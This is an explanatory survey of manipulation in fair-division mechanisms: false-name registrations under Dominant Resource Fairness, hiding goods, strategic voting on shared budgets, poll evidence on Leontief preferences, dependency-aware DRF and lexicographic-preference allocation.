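Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) gives every registered agent the same dominant share, so an agent can gain by registering more than once. In the cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 gigabytes of memory, agent 1 has the demand vector (1/2, 1) and agent 2 has (1, 1/6). If agent 1 opens a second account with the same demands, memory runs out when each of the three accounts has a dominant share of 6/13. Agent 1's total dominant share rises from 2/3 to 12/13, and it runs 4.2 tasks instead of 3.

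| Accounts held by agent 1 | Accounts held by agent 2 | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Under every rule with the sharing incentive, an agent can sometimes gain by registering twice. Suppose two agents both need CPUs and memory in equal proportion, so each gets half of everything. If one of them registers twice, the rule must guarantee each of the three accounts the value of a third of everything, so the cheat gets 2/3.

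Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, and auction theorists call it false-name bidding. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) reports that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is strategyproof but not safe against false names, and that no efficient auction for combinations of goods is safe against them.

An allocation can be fair among accounts but unfair among the people behind them. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) proves this for a different allocation rule, and DRF has the same problem. If agent 1 opens three accounts, no account envies another, but agent 2 prefers agent 1's three bundles combined to its own. The paper concludes that the first defence is to make identities costly to create.

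Voters on a shared budget can gain in the same way if each name controls an equal part of the money. If two voters' ideal splits are (1/3, 2/3) and (6/7, 1/7), the Nash product rule divides the budget equally. If the first voter votes under two names, the split becomes (1/3, 2/3), which is that voter's ideal.

Donors who bring their own money can't gain by using several names, because the rule weights each name by its contribution. If a donor divides her money between two names and reports honestly under both, the overall split stays the same. If she lies under either name, the effect is the same as a lie by a coalition of two donors who share her preferences. Any such lie that changes the split hurts at least one member of the coalition, so it hurts her.

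### Hiding goods

In a market, an agent that owns goods may gain by making them scarcer. Polak recounts earlier proofs that traders can profit by withholding or even destroying some of their goods, and adds that the possible gain has no upper limit.

In the earlier market where agent 1 owns 90 per cent of the CPUs and 10 per cent of the memory, CPUs are free and agent 1's utility is only 0.1 if both agents are honest. If agent 1 destroys a tenth of its CPUs, CPUs become scarce and memory becomes free, so agent 1's utility rises to 0.9 and agent 2's falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Polak notes that lying about goods is usually harder than lying about preferences, because others can inspect goods.

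An agent can't gain by hiding goods when trade happens at a preset price. Hiding them changes only the trade the agent appears to want. It still can't trade more than the other agent wants to, and honesty already gives it the best trade within that limit.

Donors have no reason to hide money either, if they care only about what the charities receive. Brandt and colleagues prove that a donor is strictly better off contributing more.

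### Tying shares to ownership

The version of DRF for agents who contributed different amounts raises the utility each could reach alone by the same factor. If every account has to report some need for every good, no agent can gain under this rule by misreporting its proportions, using false names or hiding goods, even in combination.

1. Suppose f′ is no larger than f. Each of agent 1's accounts gets at most f′ times the goods registered in its name. Hidden goods don't grow, and f′ is never below 1, so agent 1 ends with at most f′ times everything it owned. Its utility is at most f′ times what it could reach alone, and honesty gives it f times that amount.
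2. Suppose f′ is larger than f. The other agents' bundles grow, so they take more of the good that runs out when agent 1 is honest. Agent 1 was using all it had of that good and now has less, even counting what it hid.

The guarantee can fail without the requirement that every account needs every good. Suppose each agent in the cluster owns half of both goods, so the honest utilities are 2/3 each. Agent 1 opens one account that owns its CPUs and claims to need only CPUs, and another that does the same with memory. CPUs run out immediately, at a factor of 1, but the memory account doesn't need them and gets all the memory that agent 2 leaves. Agent 1 then has half of the CPUs and 11/12 of the memory, for a utility of 11/12, while agent 2 drops to 1/2. This works only if agent 1 can combine goods from both accounts, which it can't do if each account gets its own sealed container.

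The rule doesn't prevent agents from merging. Suppose one agent owns half the CPUs, another owns half the memory, a third owns the rest, and all three need both goods equally. The first two can run nothing alone, and the rule multiplies what each agent could run alone, so they get nothing. If the first gives its CPUs to the second and withdraws, the second can claim half the cluster and share it with the first. *Variable population manipulations of reallocation rules in economies with single-peaked preferences* (2022) describes rules that are safe against such mergers, but only for a single good of which each agent has an ideal amount.

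### How people compare budgets

For shared budgets, the Leontief assumption is a claim about how people judge splits that differ from their ideal. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, tested it with polls in Israel. Each participant entered an ideal budget, usually for three or four government ministries, and then chose between pairs of other budgets. The paper describes 67 polls with 5,162 responses, of which 3,239 passed two attention checks. (Its abstract gives different totals.)

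The models can rank budgets differently. For someone whose ideal is (50, 30, 20), the budget (41, 30, 29) has a smaller total difference from the ideal than (43, 26, 31), but the second is better by the Leontief standard because every ministry gets at least 86 per cent of its ideal amount.

In ten polls with four ministries, participants saw ten pairs on which two models strongly disagreed. Only 42 per cent answered all ten in line with either model. For the four polls that included Leontief utility, the table shows how many participants gave at least nine answers that fitted each model.

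| Model compared with Leontief | Participants | Fitted Leontief | Fitted the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 68 | 5 | 29 |
| Straight-line distance | 62 | 8 | 33 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 63 | 3 | 37 |
| Cosine similarity | 62 | 9 | 30 |

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two budgets. The Kullback–Leibler divergence comes from information theory, and ranking budgets by it is the same as ranking them by a Cobb–Douglas utility with the ideal shares as weights. Voters with such preferences can manipulate the Nash product rule. In the earlier example, an agent's lie changed the split from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (5/12, 7/24, 7/24). This raises the geometric mean of spending on the two items the agent wants from 0.333 to 0.349, so a Cobb–Douglas agent gains from the lie.

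Another poll tested a prediction that the Leontief model shares with the distance models. Someone whose ideal budget is (40, 30, 30) should like (40, 15, 45) and (40, 45, 15) equally, because each moves half of one ministry's money to another ministry with the same ideal share. But 13 of 31 participants favoured the same ministry in all ten pairs, so they apparently cared which ministry lost money, not only how much it lost relative to their ideal.

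These results count against the Leontief model, but they don't cover every use of it. The polls generally avoided budgets that gave an item nothing, which is where Leontief utility differs most sharply from the alternatives. They were also about public spending in one country, not charity.

Broader assumptions about preferences matched people's choices better. In one poll, participants compared pairs of budgets that lay on a straight line towards their ideal budget, and 63 of 84 chose the closer one in at least nine of ten pairs. With only two items, the Nash product rule is strategyproof if everyone always prefers the closer budget in such pairs. With three or more items, its guarantee depends on an assumption that few participants satisfied. Amster and colleagues recommend testing such assumptions in each city before relying on a rule.

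### Computing needs that don't grow in proportion

Computing jobs may not need resources in fixed proportions either, though their needs are easier to measure than a voter's preferences. *Dependency-Aware Dominant Resource Fairness for Multi-Tenant Multi-Resource Systems* (Braik, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) studies mobile networks whose tenants share radio capacity, processing speed and bandwidth. In its main example, the fraction of requested radio capacity a tenant can use is roughly the square of the fraction of requested processing speed it gets, so half the speed supports only about a quarter of the radio capacity. A rule that gives the tenant half of everything it requested therefore wastes much of the radio capacity.

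Their rule, DDRF, lets each tenant report how its needs are linked. It fully serves tenants with small demands, then equalises the others' largest shares, counting only goods for which total demand exceeds supply. Among the allocations that meet these conditions, it picks the one that satisfies the largest total fraction of the tenants' demands. In the example, tenants can use about 66 per cent of the system's capacity under DDRF and 35 per cent under DRF. Part of this gap arises because the version of DRF in the comparison stops once the smallest tenant has all it asked for.

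Braik and colleagues prove that DDRF is efficient under some technical conditions. They leave the sharing incentive, envy-freeness and strategyproofness to future work, but one of their examples is enough to show that DDRF is not strategyproof, even when needs are proportional.

Two tenants share 10 units each of two goods. Tenant 1 needs (6, 9) and tenant 2 needs (8, 1). If both report honestly, only good 1 is scarce, so DDRF gives each tenant 5 units of it, and tenant 2 gets 62.5 per cent of what it needs. If tenant 2 asks for (8, 2) instead, total demand for good 2 rises to 11, making it scarce too. Tenant 1's largest demand for a scarce good is now 9/10 of the supply instead of 6/10. To equalise the tenants' largest shares, the rule gives tenant 1 (4, 6) and tenant 2 (6, 1.5). Tenant 2 now gets 75 per cent of what it needs, while tenant 1 falls from 83 to 67 per cent. Under DRF, tenant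 2 would have received 6 units of good 1 by reporting honestly. The lie works under DDRF because one tenant's report can change which of another tenant's shares counts.

A rule can still be strategyproof when needs don't grow in proportion, if agents have generalized Leontief preferences. Suppose agent 1 needs a bandwidth share equal to the square of its CPU share, while agent 2 needs a CPU share half as large as its bandwidth share. If the rule equalises the agents' largest shares, bandwidth runs out when both reach 62 per cent. Agent 1 then gets 62 per cent of the CPUs and 38 per cent of the bandwidth. If it instead claims to need CPUs and bandwidth in a fixed ratio of 1 to 0.38, it gets 67 per cent of the CPUs but 25 per cent of the bandwidth, so it can use only 50 per cent of the CPUs.

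The proof assumes that every agent needs some of every good, can always use more, and needs more of every good as its utility grows. The last condition excludes some agents that DDRF allows, such as tenants that can substitute one good for another.

### When spare goods have some value

One refinement of Leontief preferences uses spare goods to break ties. If two outcomes have the same smallest ratio of received to wanted amounts, the agent compares the second-smallest ratios, then the third, and so on.

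Brandt and colleagues report that all their results for shared budgets carry over to these preferences. Strategyproofness still holds because any lie that changes the split lowers the smallest ratio for at least one of the liars, so ties never arise.

DRF is no longer strategyproof after the change. In the cluster, agent 2 can get 4 spare gigabytes by exaggerating its need for memory, without running fewer tasks, so it benefits from the lie if spare memory has any value to it. Trade at a preset price remains strategyproof, because an agent's smallest ratio rises with every step towards its favourite trade and falls with every step away from it.

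### When one good matters more than all the others

*Allocation of Divisible Goods Under Lexicographic Preferences* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2012) studies agents who rank the goods and prefer any extra amount of a higher-ranked good to any amount of lower-ranked ones. Unlike Leontief agents, these agents don't need goods in combination. Each is due a fixed total quantity. Under the *Synchronized Greedy* mechanism, all agents start and finish at the same time, and each takes its favourite remaining good at a constant speed.

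The mechanism is efficient, and it is envy-free if all agents are due the same quantity. It is strategyproof if the supply of every good is at least as large as the quantity due to any one agent. It also protects against cheating by a coalition if the supply of every good is at least as large as the combined quantity due to the coalition's members.

Without this condition, an agent can gain by lying. Suppose there is one unit each of goods A, B and C, and two agents are due 1.5 units each. Agent 1 ranks the goods A, B, C, and agent 2 ranks them B, C, A. If both are honest, agent 1 gets all of A and half of C. Agent 1 can instead claim to like B best and take half of it before it runs out. Agent 2 takes none of A in the meantime, so agent 1 still gets all of A, plus half of B instead of half of C. When the condition holds, an agent that gets more than its top choice always shares every good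 with another agent, who gets more of it if the first agent delays.

Schulman and Vazirani also let agents rank fixed mixtures of goods. The mechanism stays efficient and envy-free but is no longer strategyproof. In their example, four agents are each due one unit of goods in total, and there is one unit each of A and B and two units of C. Agent 1 wants A, then B, then C. Agents 2 and 3 want A and B in equal parts, then C. Agent 4 wants B, then C, then A. If all four report honestly, A and B run out halfway through, and agent 1 gets half a unit of A and half a unit of C.

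If agent 1 claims to like B best, B runs out after a third of the time. Agents 2 and 3 can't use A without B, so they switch to C and leave the rest of A to agent 1. Agent 1 ends up with 2/3 of a unit of A and 1/3 of a unit of B. It gains because the other agents need goods in fixed proportions, even though it doesn't.
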